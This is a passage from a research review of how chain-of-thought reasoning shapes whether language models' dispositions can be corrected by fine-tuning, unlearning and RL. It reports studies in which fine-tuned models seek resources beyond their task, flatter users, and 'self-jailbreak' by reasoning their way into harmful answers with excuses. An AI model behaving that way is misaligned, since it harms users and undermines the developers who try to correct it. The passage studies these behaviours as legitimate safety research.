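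The chain had much less influence on the other options. On the questions with three options, differences between models accounted for 71% of the variation in how well their rankings matched the human ranking on one set, and 82% on the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought concentrates probability on one answer but does little to shape how the model ranks the alternatives. Even so, the models' probabilities were closer to the spread of human answers after reasoning than before in 19 of 21 comparisons.

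If the flattering model ends its chain by deciding to encourage the founder, it will almost certainly write an encouraging answer, even if a frank one was reasonably likely at the start. The same mechanism could help with correction, because a chain that ends in favour of frankness should settle the answer just as firmly. Another model's chain worked about as well as the model's own, so the commitment seems to come from the text and may disappear when the text is removed. Chen and colleagues did not test this by withdrawing evidence or arguing for another answer afterwards.

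### When the support for an answer disappears

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, test how models respond when evidence is withdrawn. In their simplest task, a model must choose from three candidates, picking whoever has priority, or whoever has the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose B has priority and the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The model should still pick B if B has the highest score, and otherwise switch to the candidate who does.

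They tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and on three others adapted from existing benchmarks. After the withdrawal, each model answered either directly or after giving a brief reason. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
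| Tracking a person's location | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic in everyday language | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic with facts and rules | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result because the models had answered almost every initial question correctly. Once B lost priority, they abandoned it more than half the time even when it was still the right choice. This is mostly the opposite of belief perseverance, because the models gave up an answer that the remaining evidence supported.

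The models' explanations suggest that this happened because some models treated a candidate who had lost priority as if the candidate had been removed. In one case, two Gemma models correctly stated that the highest score now decided the answer, then chose a candidate with 774 points over the original one, who had 837. The high accuracy when the answer should change is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a model that always dropped the original candidate and took the better of the other two would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should stay the same. OLMo-3-7B came close to this, scoring 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay the same. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, scored at least 97.8% in both cases without writing any reasoning.

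Reasoning helped most models compare the remaining evidence. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate 17.1% of the time when it answered directly and 97.5% when it gave a reason first, and it always changed its answer when it should have. Two smaller models came closer to perseverance. With reasoning, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 97.5% when the answer should stay the same, but fell from 55.8% to 43.2% when it should change. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 3 points in the first case and fell by 15 in the second. Reasoning may have made these two models more likely to keep their original answer, whether or not it was still correct.

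The location task was also an exception when models answered directly. They did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same, which could mean that they sometimes kept a location after losing the report that supported it. The difference disappeared when they gave a brief reason.

However, the models gave all their first answers without reasoning and reasoned only after the withdrawal, whereas the students in the firefighter study wrote their explanations before the debriefing. Park and colleagues therefore tested whether reasoning helps a model revise an answer, not whether earlier reasoning makes the answer harder to revise. A closer copy of the human experiment would ask one group of models to explain their first choice and another to write something unrelated of the same length, then withdraw the support and have both groups answer again without reasoning.

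The material would also need to change, because "B has priority" gives a model little to explain. The students could find a general cause that still seemed plausible without the invented cases.

The first answer itself seemed to do little to hold the models back. When Park and colleagues stopped the final position in the prompt from drawing on that answer, accuracy in the candidate task changed by about one point in either direction. Blocking access to the original evidence instead lowered accuracy by 12 points in cases where the model should have kept its answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because the blocked information could still reach the final answer by other routes.

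Instructions to reconsider the remaining evidence did not help much either. The best type raised accuracy by an average of 3 points when the answer should stay. Fine-tuning worked far better on the task used for training. The researchers trained five of the models on correct answers to the candidate task, without including any reasoning, and all five then kept the right candidate at least 98.8% of the time. The same training added only 2 to 6 points on average in the other tasks when the answer should stay. A model's response to withdrawn support thus seems to be partly a habit that developers can change, but mostly for tasks similar to the ones they train on.

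### Standing firm and accepting correction

Making a model firmer can keep it from changing its answers too readily, but can also make it harder to correct. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They gave nine models 800 medical questions, then challenged each correct answer over three turns without offering new evidence. Some challenges only expressed doubt. Others came from a supposed chief of medicine, used a false physiological argument, or warned that the patient would die.

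DeepSeek R1 still gave its correct answer after the third challenge 86% of the time, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V3.2. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, which they think lets a model rely on its own logic. But the two models differ in other ways, and other results fit this explanation less well. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model built for complex medical reasoning, kept only 7% of its correct answers.

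Xiao and colleagues tried to make models firmer by fine-tuning them on dialogues in which DeepSeek R1 kept a correct diagnosis under pressure. They also tested whether models that started with a wrong answer would accept valid clinical evidence against it. The table compares their method with two earlier ones. Its pressure figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, which kept only 1.6% of its correct answers before any of this training.

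| Training method | Correct answers kept under pressure | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience-oriented fine-tuning (Xiao and colleagues) | 99.8% | 59.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% |

The method that was best at getting models to keep correct answers was the worst at getting them to accept corrections. It still had the highest combined score, at 90%, compared with 36% for DuET-PD. But about three-quarters of the first answers were right, so the combined score gave far more weight to keeping an answer than to changing one. Xiao and colleagues give no correction rate for an untrained model, so it isn't clear how much their method lowered that rate.

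The explicit reasoning in the training dialogues does not seem to explain the lost openness by itself. In a sample dialogue about a virus, the assistant gives the same answer with a short reason at all four turns, and one reason is that emotional appeals do not alter the science. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on R1's reasoning from the first turn, before any pressure, it kept 6.4% of its correct answers. Good medical reasoning alone therefore added very little firmness, and nearly all of the gain depended on the later turns.

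Those later turns combined reasons with repeated examples of not giving in. A model could fit them by learning that only new evidence should change a diagnosis, or by learning to repeat its first answer. The correction rate suggests the model learned some of both, since a model that always repeated itself would never have accepted a correction. Xiao and colleagues did not train a version on the same dialogues with the reasons removed, so we can't tell from their study whether the reasons made the model firmer or helped it recognise good evidence.

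Expressing a view does not always strengthen it in a model. Psychologists have found that people who express an attitude repeatedly become more resistant to persuasion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested something similar by asking six models to state their confidence with each answer while another model argued for a falsehood. Stating confidence lowered average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. However, a confidence rating contains no reasons, so this does not test what happens when a model explains itself.

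The same study shows that firmness in conversation is a poor guide to how a model responds to fine-tuning. The researchers trained each model to resist persuasion on 400 examples of questions where it had given way. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60% to 99%, but that of Llama 3.3-70B, which changed its answers easily when someone argued with it, rose only from 13% to 14%. The training methods differed, with OpenAI's own service used for GPT-4o-mini and small adapters for the open models, and a larger dataset might have worked better. Simply telling the Llama model to maintain correct answers raised its resistance to 39%.

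## How models trained to reason respond to corrective fine-tuning

To test directly whether reasoning training makes dispositions harder to correct, an experimenter would take two copies of one model, train only one to write a long chain of thought, give both the same habit at the same strength, and then fine-tune both on the same corrective data. A literature search found no study that did this for a disposition, although one may exist. Baines and colleagues ran RL with and without thinking on the trading-ship task, but the two runs differed greatly in length. The closest evidence comes from a study that fine-tuned one model and then tested the same weights with reasoning switched on and off.

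Comparing released models is a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning, because a developer's reasoning model and chat model usually differ in much more than reasoning. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), some comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models suggested that reasoning badly damaged a quality the paper calls warm restraint. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models without changing the weights, reasoning did not significantly lower the warm restraint score in any of them and raised it in three.

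### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can answer directly or after a chain of thought. Each copy trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. None of the training answers included a chain of thought. Kaplan then tested every copy in both modes, using requests for medical advice and questions that gave the model a chance to gain more resources, access or independence than its task needed, where the aligned answer was to decline.

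This training worked against good dispositions, but a correction also adds examples that contradict what the model already does. The last two columns of the table give the percentage-point fall in aligned answers about resources, relative to the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
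|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 25% | 8% | 0% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 42% | 2% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 51% | 4% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 54% | 7% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

Someone who tested the copy trained on 75% harmful answers only with reasoning on would have concluded that those answers had almost no effect. Kaplan also measured how far the network's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. In this copy it had moved 71% as far as in the fully harmful copy, which matches the change in behaviour without reasoning. Other changes also affect this measure, since training on correct advice alone moved the activity even further. Still, the weights had clearly changed, and reasoning prevented most of that change from showing in the answers.

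After training on correct advice, the model gave the aligned answer to the resource questions 96.6% of the time with reasoning and 87.8% without. At 75% harmful answers, the log-odds of an aligned answer fell by 0.3 with reasoning and 1.7 without. If they had fallen by 1.7 in both modes, the rate with reasoning would have dropped by about 12 points instead of 1, so the higher starting rate explains only part of the difference. In the fully harmful copy, the rate dropped by 12 points with reasoning and 43 without, but the falls in log-odds were much closer, at 1.7 and 2.2.

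The two modes may also have started from different rates on the medical questions, although they look better matched there because neither gave any harmful advice after training on correct answers. A test of 240 questions can't distinguish a true rate of 0.4% from one of 0.03%. If those had been the starting rates without and with reasoning, the same shift in log-odds would have produced the final rates of 54% and 7%. The result at 75% on the resource questions is therefore the best evidence that reasoning did more than preserve an initial difference between the modes.

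Kaplan suggests two main reasons for this protection. The training answers contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the developer's original safety training. In a further experiment, reasoning chains of only 256 tokens reduced the fall at 75% from 21 points to 5, even though most were cut off before they finished.

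Kaplan then replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence. The fall was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter. Some of the effect may come from having any text before the answer, but the filler's effect was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons. The reasoning was about as aligned as the answers, so the model wasn't arguing for the bad option and then giving a good answer.

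If the same holds for corrections, a flattering model trained on 2,000 frank answers without chains of thought might become frank when it answers directly but still flatter when it reasons first. Its weights would have changed as much as any other model's, but the answers people usually see would not. This is most likely if the model learned to flatter through its reasoning. If it learned from answers without reasoning, the habit may mainly affect direct answers, which training on direct answers can correct. Kaplan proposes fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included, which would help separate these explanations.

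### Knowledge that survives in the chain of thought

Unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, can also change answers without changing the reasoning behind them. *REDaCT* (2026) counts unlearning in a reasoning-trained model as successful only if it removes the influence of the unwanted data from both the answers and the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) first tested a method designed for ordinary models, which scrambles the network's internal representations of hazardous text, on Qwen2.5-14B and a related model trained to reason on DeepSeek R1's output. Judging by their answers to multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, both models forgot it. The reasoning model's answers were not obviously more resistant to unlearning, but its chains of thought still contained some of the hazardous knowledge.

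The researchers then extended the method to scramble representations of the model's reasoning about the hazardous text. The table shows the results for two reasoning-trained models. A reasoning chain counts as revealing if it adds relevant knowledge, rules out a wrong option or supports the right one.

| Model and method | Correct answers | Revealing chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 62% | 72% |
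| 8B, standard method | 31% | 20% |
| 8B, reasoning targeted too | 31% | 1% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 76% | 86% |
| 14B, standard method | 31% | 31% |
| 14B, reasoning targeted too | 31% | 0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so both methods removed most of the models' ability to answer. Inserting an empty chain of thought, to make the model skip its reasoning, hardly reduced the leaks. Targeting the reasoning almost eliminated them. It also reduced the 8B model's accuracy on maths and science tests to zero, until Wang and colleagues added a term that preserved its representations of maths reasoning. Training could therefore remove knowledge from the chain of thought when it targeted the reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring that knowledge back.

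Text that remains in a chain of thought after unlearning is also uncertain evidence of what the weights retain. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, trained a model on biographies of 60 invented authors, each repeated in the chain of thought before the answer. They then applied unlearning only to the answers. When given the first few tokens of a memorised phrase, the model still produced the whole phrase in 60% of its answers and 83% of its chains of thought.

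This gap depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer, so it may not show that the weights retained more than appeared in the answers. When the researchers replaced the chain with a short neutral sentence, the phrase appeared in only 37% of answers, but in a second training run the same replacement raised the rate to 100%. No unlearning step had targeted the chain, so the model may partly have been repeating wording it had learned to write there.

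Researchers who edit facts in models report a similar problem. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that editing methods that change a model's weights work less well on reasoning-oriented models than on general-purpose ones. The edited model can produce the right next token, but its reasoning often returns to the outdated fact. *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that such failures have gone unnoticed because the standard tests don't evaluate the reasoning.

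When reasoning-trained models fail to reason well about a new fact, the edit may have damaged them, even if the old fact was not unusually resistant. The comparison is between different models, and editing can damage any of them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that even a small edit can be large compared with how much a network's representations normally vary in some directions. They found that editing weights consistently damaged models' core abilities, and that letting the model look up the new facts worked better.

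### How easily later training disturbs reasoning

Corrective fine-tuning may also stop a model from reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate chain of thought. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing usable chains of thought on chemistry questions altogether. Their accuracy on those questions still improved, to between 50% and 57%, so testing only the answers would not have revealed the loss.

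Qwen3-8B also reasoned less on maths problems, although its training contained none. It wrote a complete chain for 60% of them and was right 98% of the time when it did. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have been right on only about half of the rest:

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 = 0.53

The model could still reason well, but it did so less often.

Fine-tuning a model on 2,000 plain answers to correct flattery might make it frank partly by teaching it to skip the reasoning that led to flattery. Good results would then hide the risk of the flattery returning if later training or a change of settings brings the reasoning back. None of these experiments tested whether this happens with a disposition, but a developer could check by starting a chain of thought for the corrected model and seeing whether it leads to flattery.

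Two changes to fine-tuning can limit the damage. Twist and colleagues marked where the reasoning would go but left that part out of the loss, so that training did not reward the model for leaving it empty. This kept Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B reasoning reliably on maths and code. Training on reasoning chains written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for some models. But OLMo-3-7B then completed its reasoning on only 22% of maths problems, fewer than with the first method, so putting reasoning into the corrective data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep reasoning.

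Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's reasoning when the model still starts a chain of thought. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0% on maths after one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Twenty larger updates on puzzles with answers but no reasoning reduced it to 22.5%. The experimenters started the chain for the model in every test, so these losses were not simply a result of answering too soon. The copy trained on fresh solutions stayed at about 95% through both rounds of fine-tuning.

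Twenty updates on reasoned replies to ordinary chat prompts, which contained very little maths, restored almost all of the lost maths accuracy. Adding "Wait" when the model stopped early recovered only 41% of the extra loss after a short run of harsher instruction training and 6.5% after training on the puzzles. If a correction suppresses flattering reasoning in the same way, changing the prompt might not reveal that reasoning, even though a little unrelated training could restore it.

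Starting the later training with new adapter weights prevented the loss caused by the everyday instructions. Mixing in original solutions as 6.25% of each batch prevented it in a milder stage of training. Whether later training damages reasoning therefore depends partly on how developers carry it out.

### Why a fragile skill can coexist with a stubborn disposition

Dispositions learned through reasoning may be harder to remove than these results suggest, because solving a problem can require a series of correct steps, while a disposition may need only one consideration to tip the answer. If a solution has 50 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, the whole solution is right 0.999⁵⁰ = 95% of the time. If later training lowers the rate for each step to 99%, the whole solution is right only 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time.

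Suppose a model flatters whenever at least one of five considerations occurs to it, such as that founders need encouragement or that this user seems proud of the plan. If each occurs independently 60% of the time, the model flatters in 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of cases. Training that halves the chance of each one still leaves it flattering in 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of cases, whereas a change of less than one percentage point per step badly damages the skill.

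The five considerations would be much easier to remove if they all depended on one idea in the network, because weakening that idea would weaken all five. Training could also make the model answer without using any of them. The example shows only that a disposition can be hard to remove even when a skill is easily lost.

Corrective data may also weaken a model's habit of reasoning on more topics than it weakens flattery. Any example answered without a chain of thought trains the model to skip reasoning, but only examples where it could have flattered the user train it to be frank. If those examples are all about business plans, the habit of reasoning could weaken on every topic while flattery weakens only on business plans.

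Kaplan's models show some of this difference, because fine-tuning disturbed their ability to finish reasoning more than the disposition they expressed in it. The original model almost never ran out of tokens before answering. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone, it ran out at least once on 30% of the test questions, and most of the other fine-tuned copies did so about as often. But with reasoning on, the answers about resources hardly changed until harmful advice made up 90% of the training data.

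### When reasoning training weakens safety behaviour

Reasoning does not always favour an earlier disposition. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
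| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Reasoning made all four models more likely to comply. But in Kaplan's tests of the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of aligned answers about resources from 83% to 96%. These results don't conflict, because the tests and models were different, but we can't safely assume that reasoning will bring out a model's better dispositions.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on a set of maths word problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. The rate barely changed when the models only had to copy text from the same problems, so the effect seems to come from learning to reason through the problems rather than from reading about maths.

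The style of the reasoning mattered even more. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first answer. Training on these raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by an average of about 15 points. With the shortcuts removed, the average rise was about 2 points, and the rate fell in five of the models. None of the solutions contained harmful material, so changing how a model reasons about maths can alter a disposition unrelated to maths.

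Yan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' neurons. They found that maths training changed the neurons especially important for refusing harmful requests more than it changed a comparison set. They also measured how far safety fell as maths performance rose within the same group of neurons. This measure was higher after training on the shortcuts, and it correlated with how much safe behaviour the models lost.

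If reasoning and safety share neurons, training a model to reason can disturb its dispositions instead of protecting them. Correcting a bad disposition might then also damage the model's reasoning. The correlation between this overlap and the loss of safety doesn't prove that the overlap caused the loss, since both could result from a larger overall change in the weights.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger effects when they compared models before and after reasoning training on subjects such as maths and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Depending on the model, the chain of thought for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers contained an excuse, such as that the user was probably testing security or that the question was hypothetical.

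The three models that the researchers asked to classify the requests still labelled 95–99% of them unsafe, but argued that helping was acceptable. gpt-oss-20b did the same under opposing RL, but these three models had not been trained with rewards for harmful answers. The comparison covers only how reasoning training changes dispositions, not later correction, but it shows how easily a model can stop refusing even when it can still identify a request as harmful.

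A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. One of the models had learned to reason from 1,000 examples in science, maths and puzzles. Yong and Bach trained it again from the same starting point, adding 50 examples (less than 5% of the training data) that showed reasoning about safety policies before a response. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the safety benchmarks and kept its scores in maths and science.

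However, about 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the chain of thought. The model had become less compliant overall and usually refused despite the excuse. The correction changed the outcome of the reasoning without removing the arguments that used to lead to harm. Those arguments might matter again if later training made the model more compliant, but Yong and Bach did not test this. They also added the 50 safety examples during reasoning training, which prevented a problem, and correcting a finished model may take more.

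### Correcting answers and correcting reasons

Yong and Bach got good results with fifty examples of safety reasoning, but they did not compare these with fifty plain refusals, which might also have worked. Wang and colleagues came closer to this comparison by applying their two unlearning methods to a safety dataset. The table gives the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful or disguised requests.

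| Model | Before | Standard method | Reasoning targeted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 52% | 64% | 84% |
| 14B | 60% | 70% | 86% |

Targeting the reasoning as well added at least 16 points in both models, and the models kept nearly all of their ability in maths and science. This is good evidence that a correction can achieve more when it targets the model's reasoning. But this method also used an extra training objective and extra data, which may explain some of the gain. It also works by disrupting unwanted reasoning, whereas a developer correcting flattery would usually want to teach the model better reasons.

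One way to do that is to write better reasons into the training examples. Another is to reward only the answer but control where the reasoning starts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used the second approach after finding that models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. When they had four models in a family of five continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by the fifth, the least safe, the four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the opening came from the safest model instead, the average for the other four rose from 44% to 64%.

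Their training method gives the model practice in overcoming this weakness. The reasoning chain begins with another model's argument, which favors complying if the request is harmful and refusing if it is harmless. The model writes the rest of the chain and the answer, and a grader scores the answer. Training changes only the probabilities of the text the model wrote itself, so the model learns to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one. In the standard version, half of the safety prompts come with such a start, which can be up to 500 words long.

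The researchers used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. They compared the method with ordinary RL on the same prompts. These are the results for the 8B model.

| Test | Before | Ordinary RL | RL with flawed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| The same requests after a flawed start | 45% | 79% | 99% |
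| Safe answers to disguised requests | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 90% | 78% | 92% |

Ordinary RL had already made the model safe when it began its own reasoning. Training with flawed starts mainly taught it to recover from bad reasoning, which also helped it handle disguised requests that came without a flawed start. The model answered harmless requests more helpfully than after ordinary RL, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. A 14B model showed a similar pattern on the safety tests.

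Starting the chains with safe reasoning had the opposite effect, leaving the model less safe than ordinary RL did. Peng and colleagues think the model could earn its reward by continuing the safe reasoning it had been given, without learning to correct mistakes. With the type of RL they used, the model also learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed. Supplying good reasons may therefore be a poor way to correct a model by RL, even though it can help in supervised training. Giving every safety prompt a flawed start also worked less well, apparently because the model had no practice at starting safe reasoning itself.

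Peng and colleagues tested how well the recovery withstood repeated pressure. They gave the 8B model a flawed start, let it respond, told it to ignore what it had written, and inserted the flawed start again. By the third round, the model trained with flawed starts was still safe 97% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary RL. When they replaced its entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so that it could write only the answer, the rates were 98% and 70%. They applied this pressure only through the text given to the model and did not fine-tune the finished models toward harm, so the tests do not show whether the correction would survive further training.

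To apply the method to flattery, a developer could start half of the chains of thought with the idea that founders need encouragement, then reward frank answers. Before training, the 8B model gave safe answers after 45% of flawed starts, so RL had many safe answers to reinforce. A model that gave frank answers after only 1% of flawed starts might need some supervised examples first.

The method resembles counter-explanation in that the reasoner has to produce the case against a starting position, and having to produce it seems to help. The model given safe reasoning to continue learned less, and people in Davies's experiments were similarly less affected by explanations they had only read. The similarity is loose, because Davies measured how long a belief persisted, while Peng and colleagues measured how well a correction worked.

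The parallel fails most clearly because a person in a counter-explanation study argues against an explanation they accepted or wrote, while the model argues against text from another model. Its recovery was almost the same when the flawed openings came from a different family of models. This suggests that it learned to recover from flawed openings in general, which may not weaken any reasons contained in its own weights.

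Explaining the opposite tends to move people back toward the middle, and no one rewards them for a particular conclusion. RL, however, rewards one conclusion over many updates, so it can move a model all the way to the other side. It could also teach a model to dismiss any argument placed at the start of its reasoning, including a good one. Peng and colleagues reduced this risk by using some flawed starts that favored complying with harmful requests and others that favored refusing harmless ones. A developer correcting flattery would similarly need some cases in which the reasoning starts too harshly and the plan deserves praise.
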